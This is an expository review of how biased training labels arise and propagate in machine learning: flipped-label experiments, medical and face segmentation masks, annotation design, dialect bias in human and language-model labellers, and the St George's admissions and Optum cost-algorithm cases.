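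Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. In Adult, the true positive rate for women falls from 0.53 to 0.05, while balanced accuracy falls only from 0.77 to 0.73. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the model classifies correctly. Women make up about 15% of Adult's high earners, so a model can miss nearly all of them and still score well. In German, average balanced accuracy rises from 0.66 to 0.70, though that is within the variation between runs.

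### Biased examples or missing ones

A common explanation for unequal error rates is too little training data from the disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the group's training examples and keeping correct labels on the rest. Deleting 80% of the women in Adult left the gap at 0.09. Deleting all of them raised it to 0.21, the same gap as flipping one in five of their positive labels. In the X-rays, deleting all the women raised the gap to 0.06, less than the 0.09 from flipping one label in five.

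A model can presumably do without a group's examples when the features predict the target in roughly the same way for everyone, but they don't always, and the kind of model matters too. With a random forest instead of logistic regression, removing all women from Adult tripled the gap from 0.10 to 0.30, more than the 0.20 that the same model showed at a flip rate of 0.2. The evidence that scarcity does little harm is therefore much stronger for a group with some examples in the data than for a group with none.

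Ceccon and colleagues also draw a more surprising conclusion, that with mildly biased labels it may be better to leave a group out of the training data altogether. For each dataset they subtracted the gap with the group included from the gap with the group left out, at a flip rate of 0.2. A negative number favours leaving the group out:

- Adult, unmarried people: −0.13 ± 0.06
- Crime: −0.11 ± 0.17
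- German: −0.09 ± 0.17
- Fitzpatrick17k: −0.05 ± 0.08
- Adult, women: −0.01 ± 0.08
- Folktables: −0.01 ± 0.06
- Compas: +0.02 ± 0.04
- NIH: +0.03 ± 0.03

Six of the eight results are negative, but only the one for unmarried people clearly exceeds its margin of error. The signs of the two exceptions, Compas and NIH, are doubtful because the gaps in the larger table imply −0.05 for Compas and −0.03 for NIH. Part of the result for unmarried people has another cause, because leaving them out narrowed the gap by 0.07 ± 0.05 even when no labels had been flipped.

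The model found 29% of unmarried high earners when it was trained on their correct labels, 22% when it was trained on the flipped ones, and 37% when it was trained on no unmarried people at all. Only 7% of unmarried people in Adult earn more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. The likely cause is that a model trained only on married people cannot learn that unmarried people rarely earn that much, so it is more likely to predict a high income for them.

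These results support the narrower claim that adding people with biased labels often brings no measurable benefit to their group. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using this finding as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing.

### Younger patients and automatic masks

Researchers can create a biased copy of a dataset by flipping labels at random or by using labels from a program already known to be worse for one group. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) could use the second method because they had MRI scans of 1,506 breast cancer patients, each with two masks, or outlines of the tumour. Radiologists had prepared one mask, and a program trained on other data had drawn the other.

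A segmentation model classifies every point in a scan as tumour or not tumour, so a mask is a large set of training labels. The usual measure of success is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two masks divided by their combined size. The score is 1 when the masks match exactly.

Models tend to do worse on younger patients, whose denser breast tissue can hide the edge of a tumour. This may be because their scans are harder or because their masks are worse. Parikh and colleagues first confirmed that the automatic masks were less accurate for younger patients, although age explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. They then trained several models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups. The table compares patients aged 40 or under with those aged 55 or over.

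| Training masks | Young | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Good automatic masks swapped in for young patients | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Good automatic masks swapped in for older patients | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Radiologists', with equal shares of hard cases | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| All automatic | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

All these scores use the radiologists' masks as the reference standard. When the researchers scored the first model against the automatic masks instead, its gap appeared to be 0.056, 40% larger than it really was. They call this the "biased ruler" effect.

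The two swaps tested whether poorer labels for one age group could explain the original gap of 0.040. Parikh and colleagues describe the gap as stable, but it rose to 0.057 in the second swap because older patients' scores improved. The test is weak because the new labels were close to the old ones. The swaps included only cases where two experts had rated the automatic mask as good and it already scored at least 0.80 against the radiologists' mask.

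The model with equal shares of hard cases gives better evidence about difficulty. If models did worse on younger patients only because these patients had more hard cases, balancing the shares should have closed the gap, but it barely changed. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger patients' tumours are harder to learn for reasons that a count of hard cases doesn't capture. In the radiologists' masks, these tumours are 66% larger on average and vary more in size. However, "hard" here largely means that the automatic program had done badly, and with only two categories, one group's hard cases could easily be harder than another's.

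Training on automatic masks for all patients lowered all the scores, but by 0.051 for younger patients and only 0.025 for older patients, which widened the gap by 66%. So part of the disparity was present even with the best available labels, and biased labels added to it. The size of that addition is uncertain because the significance tests compare age groups within each model, not the gaps between models.

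Parikh and colleagues call this amplification, which is true compared with the model trained on radiologists' masks. It is less clear that the model became more biased than its own training labels. The share of patients whose mask scored above 0.8 was higher among older patients than younger ones, by 0.089 for the automatic masks and by 0.115 for the model trained on them. But the ratio of the younger patients' share to the older patients' share moved closer to equality, from 0.70 to 0.79, and the two calculations cover somewhat different sets of patients.

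### Shrinking the masks of women's faces

In a follow-up, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) controlled the label errors completely. They took 30,000 photographs of faces with segmentation masks, left the men's masks unchanged, and trimmed the edges of the masks for a chosen share of the women. They measured accuracy as the overlap between two masks divided by the total area the two cover.

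The true gap between men and women was 5.5 percentage points when half of the women's masks were trimmed, 17.0 when three quarters were trimmed, and 21.0 when all were trimmed. The steep rise past one half fits the theory of flipped labels. Trimming changes the labels of points at a mask's edge from positive to negative, and a classifier rejects even the clearest positives once half of their labels are flipped.

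Between one half and three quarters, the gap measured on the trimmed masks fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap tripled. A developer who had only those masks would have seen an improvement. In the breast scans, the biased masks had made the gap look too large. So even a tester who knows the labels are biased can't assume the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one.

The distance between the network's average internal representations of men and women also grew from 7.5 to 19.0 as more masks were trimmed. The photographs were the same throughout, so the biased labels had caused the network to make more use of information about gender.

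Fairness constraints helped little. Penalising unequal true and false positive rates, measured on the trimmed masks, left the gap at 5.7 points when half of the women's masks were wrong. The theoretical guarantee for equal opportunity holds only when errors are spread evenly over the positives, and these errors all lay at the edges. Another method cut the gap to 0.5 points by learning a separate adjustment for each gender during training, then applying the men's adjustment to everyone. This method relies on knowing that the men's masks are the accurate ones.

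### Patterned errors in text labels

Patterned label errors can harm a classifier more than random errors at the same rate. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the difference for a text classifier that reads a message and chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They trained it on 2,818 messages and tested it on 1,065 others, whose labels they did not alter. A language model had written all the messages and labels.

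In one version, they replaced labels with a random wrong option. In the other, they always used the wrong option that models trained on the correct labels were most likely to confuse with the right one, so a question about logging in might be labeled as a question about passwords.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% |
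| 20%, patterned | 79.4% |

Patterned errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors in 20% of the labels and nearly as much as random errors in 40%. The model trained on patterned errors was right less often than the one trained on 20% random errors, but about as confident (72% against 71% on average). A much simpler classifier that counts words and letter sequences also lost more accuracy from patterned errors (10.1 points) than from random ones (6.9 points).

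Each corrupted-label result for the main model comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which could exaggerate the difference. Their patterned errors were both concentrated on one option and plausible, so the experiment can't show which property caused the harm. It measures only the effect of errors that are consistent rather than scattered, and it did not involve groups of people.

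A language model that labels training data is likely to make similar errors across examples. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) divides the expected error of a classifier trained on such labels into parts, one of which depends only on how far the labels systematically differ from the true ones. Adding more labels from the same model cannot reduce that part.

Bias can also enter through the examples themselves. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write biographies from prompts designed to produce gender bias, then mixed these into the model's further training data at shares of up to 50%. The model's task was to name each person's profession. For every kind of bias and at every share, accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's.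 No labels had been flipped, so checking the profession label on each biography would not have revealed the problem.

*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put biased examples into a language model's prompt, had the model generate synthetic records, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. In tests with COMPAS data, the difference between the groups' true positive rates grew with the share of biased examples in the prompt.

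### Artificial errors and doubtful originals

Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels at random within a group, so their results apply best to prejudice that affects all of a group's qualified members equally. A human evaluator might instead reject only borderline candidates, or only those from certain schools. The text experiment shows that such details can change the damage considerably even when the error rate stays the same. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that their trimmed masks represent only some of the mistakes annotators make. The flip rates of 0.8 and 1 are useful for seeing how a model responds, but the experiments are not evidence that real labels are ever that bad.

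Some datasets let researchers compare labels containing errors that people really made with corrected labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses photographs of celebrities whose original labels are often subjective and inconsistent between annotators. It also uses a cleaned set of labels for whether the person's mouth is slightly open. A model trained on the cleaned labels did 10.18% better than one trained on the originals, on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. This method avoids artificial errors, but researchers can't control how many errors there are or whom they affect.

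The labels that an experiment treats as correct can be biased too. In Compas, 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants have no recorded reoffence, and Ceccon and colleagues count all of them as truly positive. If the two groups reoffended at the same rate, as Fogliato and colleagues assumed in their reanalysis, about 13% of the white defendants in this version of the data would have reoffended without being caught. Roughly one in five of the white defendants labelled positive would then be mislabelled before the experiment flipped any labels.

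In that case, the experiment would still measure how added flips change a model's agreement with the arrest record, but the true positive rate of 0.85 for white defendants would partly reflect how well the model predicts who avoids arrest. The X-ray labels may have a similar problem, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. If the software or the radiologists missed more disease in women, the test labels would contain the same omissions, and the labels would be biased even at a flip rate of zero.

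## Studies of how labels are made

Those experiments all start from existing labels. Unless labels come from administrative records such as arrests, someone has to choose the categories, write the question, recruit labellers, design the screen they use and combine several people's answers into one. Any of these choices can bias the labels in a consistent direction, even when every labeller is careful.

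### The list of categories

An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a woman in a lab coat, whom labellers may mark as a nurse more often than as a doctor or a chemist. The photograph doesn't show her job, so labellers who must choose from a list of occupations have to guess, and they may rely on a stereotype. They wouldn't have to guess if the category were "person in a lab coat".

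Merging two categories can have a similar effect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) analysed a collection of tweets that researchers often use to train detectors of toxic language. Labellers had marked each tweet as "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". Sap and colleagues used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with "offensive" and at −0.06 with "hate speech". Merging the two into a single "toxic" category would therefore produce a label that correlates with dialect, which "hate speech" alone barely does.

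The list also has to specify what counts as one item. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four standard datasets in which people had drawn boxes around objects and named them. In 5,000 images from one of them, COCO, the number of carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and the number of books from 1,161 to 3,218. The original labellers could recognise the objects, but they had often boxed a heap or a shelf as a single item, or boxed only a few of the objects in it.

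Models learn these labelling conventions. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the original labels leave out everything in certain "don't care" regions. One detector trained on KITTI scored 78.5 out of 100 against the original labels but only 27.3 against a fuller set. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, scored higher against the fuller labels, 39.4 compared with 29.2, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects that the original labels had left out.

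### The wording of the question

Suppose a school forbids meals that have any of three features, such as a high sugar content. A developer could ask labellers whether a meal has each feature and let a program apply the rule, or show labellers the rule and ask whether the meal breaks it. The two methods should logically give the same labels.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared asking people whether an item has features that a rule forbids with asking them whether it breaks the rule. They wrote an office dress code, a school meals policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum, each forbidding three features. For each rule they collected 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled every item under each method. The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage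 points for meals and pets and by under 8 points for clothes and comments.

The two methods gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, which chance alone could produce at the study's 5% significance threshold. Some of the gap between the methods may come from asking three questions, which gives a labeller three chances to say yes by mistake. If that happened 5% of the time on each question, 14% of harmless items would count as violations. But labellers also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they were judging whether an item broke the rule, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

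Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they told the feature labellers what setting the items were for. Changing the order in which people judged the violation and the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, and see less at stake in misdescribing a photograph.

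They then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using direct judgements of the rule as the reference standard. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and found more violations where people had found none. Accuracy dropped as much as it did when random errors were added to 20–40% of the labels, or when 50–95% of the data was thrown away. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reproduce human judgements should be tested on human judgements, but they leave open which way of judging is correct. The result depends on the reference standard, and a developer who preferred the literal reading of the rule would probably rank the models the other way round.

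Small changes in a question's wording also affect how people label toxic language. Sap and colleagues asked labellers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive "to you" and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, labellers found the tweet offensive to themselves in 26.9% of answers and said it could be offensive to anyone in 42.5%.

### Who labels

In the same experiment, a second group of labellers saw a note identifying each tweet's dialect. For tweets in African American English, the share of answers saying that the tweet could offend anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. In a third group, which had instructions to consider the author's likely race, it fell to 30.1%. Some of the original labels therefore reflected what the labellers didn't know about the writer. (Some labellers may also have held back so as not to seem prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues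 acknowledge.)

The classifiers they trained on the existing labels were harsher on the dialect than the labels themselves. Among tweets not labelled offensive, one classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. These tweets were unusual because the collection began with a search for terms associated with hate speech. On a broader sample of tweets by people who had stated their race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to mark a Black author's tweet as offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, cites another 2019 study, by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, which found that classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets were biased in the same direction.

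Later work suggests that recruiting more Black labellers would help less than one might hope. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and a further 173 rate about 600. In the first study, white and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Beliefs mattered more than race. In the second study, conservative participants rated such posts as more offensive, and in both studies people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. A panel balanced only by race could therefore still be skewed in its beliefs.

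Members of a targeted community can also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. They asked 21 people who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women to label posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts per slur. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs. The groups were very small, the participants had no training for the task, and the posts came without context that might have settled some cases. Even so, it would be hard to derive one authoritative "community label" from answers that differed this much.

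### Language models as labellers

Many developers now use language models for labelling because it is much cheaper. Recent studies have found that these models penalise the same dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. The table shows how the average share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

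| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Does the writer sound educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The study used only 35 pairs of texts, but the direction of the effect was very consistent across models from nine companies. Names had much smaller effects. When Törnberg changed only the name in a biography, a typically Black name raised the share of "aggressive" labels by about one point and helped by three points on hiring. An auditor who tested a model only by swapping names on job applications would conclude that it slightly favours Black applicants, and would miss the 31-point penalty for dialect.

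*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models' labels with people's on four tasks and found no clear lean towards any gender, race or level of education. This is compatible with Törnberg's result, because it concerns whose opinions the models' labels match, whereas Törnberg measured whose writing the models mark down. A model could agree equally often with Black and white labellers and still penalise Black writers. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) also looked at writers, and found that a model's errors in grading essays by non-native English speakers grew when it correctly identified the writers as non-native.

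Replacing one model with another may change the bias rather than remove it. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that, of three models, some avoided harmful labels and others applied them too freely, while all those tested on political stances labelled strong stances as milder than they were. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, the direction of a model's error tends to hold across datasets and prompts. Such consistent errors were the more damaging kind in Khan and Misri's experiment. However, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on Bangla hate speech and found that minor changes to the instructions strongly affected the labels. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that models were generally more accurate when they answered as a member of the group under attack. But Chance and colleagues' participants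 disagreed with one another, so it is doubtful that one persona can speak for a group.

The most direct evidence on whether these errors reach classifiers trained on the labels comes from Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained some on 3,800 comments labelled by people, at a cost of $316, and others on about 25,000 comments labelled by a language model, which cost $28 with GPT-5.2. When tested against human majority votes, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on human labels for three of the four base models.

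The classifiers reproduced the labellers' tendencies. A second language model, Qwen3.5, labelled 30.6% of the comments as hostile, while GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the same comments as hostile. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels made 3.2 false alarms for every missed case, compared with about 2.1 for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels or on people's. Training on either model's labels also increased the share of errors made with over 90% confidence. Depending on the base model, that share was 2–14% with human labels, 11–30% with GPT-5.2's and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would not catch these errors.

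One very large error was confined to comments about border control, where the share labelled hostile was 49 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for people, and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5. This barely affected the overall scores, so a developer who looked only at those would miss it. Hakimi and colleagues measured the topic error in the labels, not in the trained classifiers, and collected no information about the commenters. Törnberg trained no classifier. Neither study therefore tests whether a dialect penalty in a language model's labels carries over into a classifier's decisions, though the experiments with flipped labels give good reason to expect that it does.

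The evidence is weaker for reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model itself typically learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on questions and answers that a program had translated into African American English. All 17 picked the preferred answer less often than they did with the original text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

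Mire and colleagues also report that the models often give lower scores to text in African American English. All 17 did so on the machine translations, but on pairs that people had written, six significantly favoured mainstream English and nine significantly favoured African American English. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to stilted translations. The researchers can't separate the effect of prejudice among the original labellers from that of a shortage of examples in the dialect.

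### The screen

Labelling software often suggests an answer. Penquitt and colleagues measured how much this sways people by having at least 11 labellers classify each object after seeing a proposed class. For a sample of about 1,000 objects from each dataset, or from each broad category in COCO, another 11 labellers chose a class without seeing a proposal. The table shows the average share of votes for the proposed class.

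| Objects | No proposal | Class proposed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

The effect is large for kitchen items and absent for people and for KITTI's street scenes. Penquitt and colleagues attribute this to how easy the classes are to tell apart. That fits cups and bowls, but KITTI's cars and vans are also easy to confuse. Some of the difference may come from the order of the images, because labellers without proposals saw all the classes shuffled together and so couldn't get into the habit of clicking the same answer.

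A statistical correction cut the excess for kitchen items from 16.8 to 7.2 points, but it needs a sample labelled without proposals, which takes about twice as long per answer. In this project the proposals came from people who had marked the objects earlier. If a program made them, annotators with the same tendency to confirm would copy some of its mistakes into labels that look like independent human checks.

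Splitting a question in two can also change the answers. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people one question, whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and agreement was poor, at 0.175 on a scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha. They then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on the final rounds of comments. The same change cut the share of comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile from 30.2% to 21.8%. The gap between its rate and the lower human rate fell from 29 points to 1 on welfare and economic competition, but stayed at nearly 50 points on border control.

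In the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, splitting the question had the opposite effect and produced more violations, probably because the answers were combined differently. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes, so an extra question made that label less likely. A meal broke the rules if any answer was yes, so labellers had more ways to find a violation when there were more questions.

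### Merging the votes

Most datasets store one label per item, usually the one most labellers chose. Adding labellers reduces random error, but it also makes a misreading shared by most of them more likely to become the stored label. Suppose a harmless post in a dialect goes to randomly chosen labellers, one in five of whom knows the dialect. Those who know it never call the post offensive, and 70% of the others do. Each labeller then has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 probability of calling it offensive. A majority of five gets the post wrong 61% of the time, and a majority of 101 gets it wrong about 89% of the time.

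If all five had to agree, the same labellers would call the post offensive only 5.5% of the time, but this rule would also miss many offensive posts. Some methods judge labellers' competence by how well their answers match everyone else's, and give more weight to those who seem competent. In this example, such methods would probably give less weight to the one labeller who understood the post.

A merging rule can also remove items. Penquitt and colleagues kept an object only if one class had more than half of the votes. This is partly why the number of cars in one part of the Cityscapes dataset fell by 12.7%, even though the relabelling was meant to find more objects. An alternative is to store each class's share of the votes, called a soft label, and score classifiers against that. The choice doesn't always matter. When Hakimi and colleagues scored their classifiers against two kinds of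 soft label, the comparison between human and GPT-5.2 labels came out the same way for all four base models.

### What a seven-to-four vote can mean

When 11 people label an item and split seven to four, the split can arise in at least three ways. The dataset records the majority's answer, so the four dissenting votes look like mistakes, though they may not be.

Sometimes there is a right answer, and a label can be wrong even if most labellers chose it. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". A labeller who takes it for an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and someone who knows the dialect can explain why. Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, gave the first sentence 95% and the second 6%.

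In other cases the category is vague. People may all see a vehicle clearly and still disagree about whether it is a car or a van, or agree on a dog's height but not on whether the dog is "large". Looking more closely would not show that either side was mistaken.

Labellers may also understand a post perfectly but disagree about values. Chance and colleagues' interviews suggest that people's views on reclaimed slurs depend partly on their personal histories. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, people who strongly valued the freedom to say offensive things rated anti-Black posts as less racist. They may be morally wrong, and many philosophers hold that moral questions have right answers. But showing that they are wrong would take a moral argument, because checking the post again would not settle the disagreement.

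The term "incorrect label" is clear only when an annotator has misread a sentence, because the label then fails to match a fact. For a vague or contested category, someone has to decide where to draw the boundary or whose values count before anyone can say which cases are truly positive. Two reasonable decisions can give different flip rates for the same dataset.

Written guidelines can settle which label is correct. A rule that vehicles above a certain length are vans makes some "car" labels wrong. A platform can do much the same for contested speech by publishing a policy and asking labellers to apply it whatever they think of it. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a distinction, drawn by Röttger and colleagues, between datasets that record the range of people's beliefs and datasets whose labels follow one prescribed belief. In the second kind, a labeller who ignores the policy has made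 a mistake, even if the policy is bad.

I think this reply works for many cases, perhaps most of the vague ones, but it has limits. Guidelines also contain vague words. Even with two explicit questions, Hakimi and colleagues' labellers agreed less on whether a comment was negative than on whether it was about immigration. The meals and pets examples also show that people given a written rule can reach different labels from people who only report the features it mentions, so a guideline has to specify the question as well as the rule. Where labellers disagree about values, a policy settles which label is correct under that policy but leaves the original dispute to whoever writes it.

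Guidelines are also hard to apply to datasets that have already been labelled. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for COCO or KITTI, so they wrote their own after studying the existing labels. Compared with the new labels, the original labels for 5,000 COCO images were missing 16,219 boxes when a bare majority of votes was enough to count something as an object, and 2,685 when they required 80% of the votes and ignored small objects.

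## Biased labels in systems that were put to use

Penquitt and colleagues could count the boxes missing from COCO because they still had the photographs. Institutions that make decisions about people can rarely go back and check. A medical school never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done as doctors, and a welfare office doesn't know what it would have found in the applications it never checked.

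Labels can make a system like this fail in three ways. They can misrecord the target, as when an evaluator marks a strong candidate as weak. They can record a different quantity from the target, perhaps very accurately. Or they can record the target correctly after unequal treatment has already shaped it. If managers train new employees from one group less well, for example, an accurate record of everyone's performance will show that group doing worse. The remedy depends on which of these happened. More careful evaluators would correct the strong candidate's mark but wouldn't help the badly trained employees, whose records are already accurate.

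### Copying the selectors at St George's

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, developed a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, the program's rules came from a careful analysis of how the selection panel chose. By 1979, after some modification, its scores correlated 90–95% with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

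Franglen worked out the rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he did roughly what a training procedure does automatically. The panel's gradings were the labels, and he judged the program by how closely it reproduced them.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is 3% of the applicants, but equivalent to about one interview in eight.

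A test against the panel's gradings would have counted this bias as correct. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, brought it to light in December 1986 by reporting the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. Many of their colleagues did not know what the program contained, and those who did had kept quiet. The make-up of the student body could not show whether admissions were fair, because nobody knew how many people with non-European names had applied. If anything, the figures looked reassuring, since 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The commission recommended that the application form ask about racial origin so that schools could compare applicants with entrants.

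The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Hansard's *St Georges Medical School* (1988), the school accepted the finding and revised its admissions procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he could no longer expect a professorship.

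The British Medical Journal's editorial concludes that the program reflected the panel's bias and added none of its own. That is plausible, but the correlation can't establish it. The applicants who lost interviews were a small share of the total, so the program could have treated them somewhat better or worse than the panel did without changing the correlation much. Automation also made the panel's habits harder to escape, because every applicant now faced the same ones.

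The labels were an inaccurate record of applicants' promise as medical students, because the panel had marked some down for their sex or origin, but they were a perfect record of the panel's opinion, which is what the program imitated. The commission did not have to decide which of these the labels were supposed to record. It needed to show only that sex and race lowered an applicant's chances, which it could do without knowing who would have made a good doctor.

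### Spending as a measure of need

The labels in the health algorithm mentioned earlier were sums of money, so no evaluator's opinion of a patient entered them directly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied how the algorithm affected the choice of patients for extra care programmes. These programmes provide dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex needs. They are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets a place.

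Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, developed the algorithm. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, with race excluded, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling any patient who scored above the 55th percentile.

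Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

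They then trained three new models on the hospital's data with the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
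| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the model still identified people with high costs. This evidence is unusually strong for a study of a real system, because the inputs and the training method stayed the same.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that, without the bias, Black patients' share of automatic places would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure quoted more widely than the 26.7% in the table. They got it by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. That procedure uses illnesses the patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to how much a different label could raise the share.

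Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reported that Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that hospitals were meant to use the score alongside other information, above all the doctor's expertise. The study had already examined how doctors used the scores, and they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

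The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and Obermeyer and colleagues described using the new label in the live product only as a goal. It is unclear whether that happened.

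On 25 October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Government Technology. The company defended the product partly by saying that the study had validated the model as "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. That was true, but cost was the wrong reference standard. As recently as April 2026, an article in HIT Consultant (2026), a health technology publication, recommended projected cost as a practical proxy for clinical severity.

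The spending figures were accurate, but spending was the wrong target. This hurt Black patients in particular because the figures reflected unequal care. If equally sick people had received equal care, cost would still have been an imperfect measure of illness, but it would not have put one group at a disadvantage. The label therefore had two of the three faults, and each suggests a different remedy. Developers can replace the label in an afternoon, but making care more equal takes much longer.

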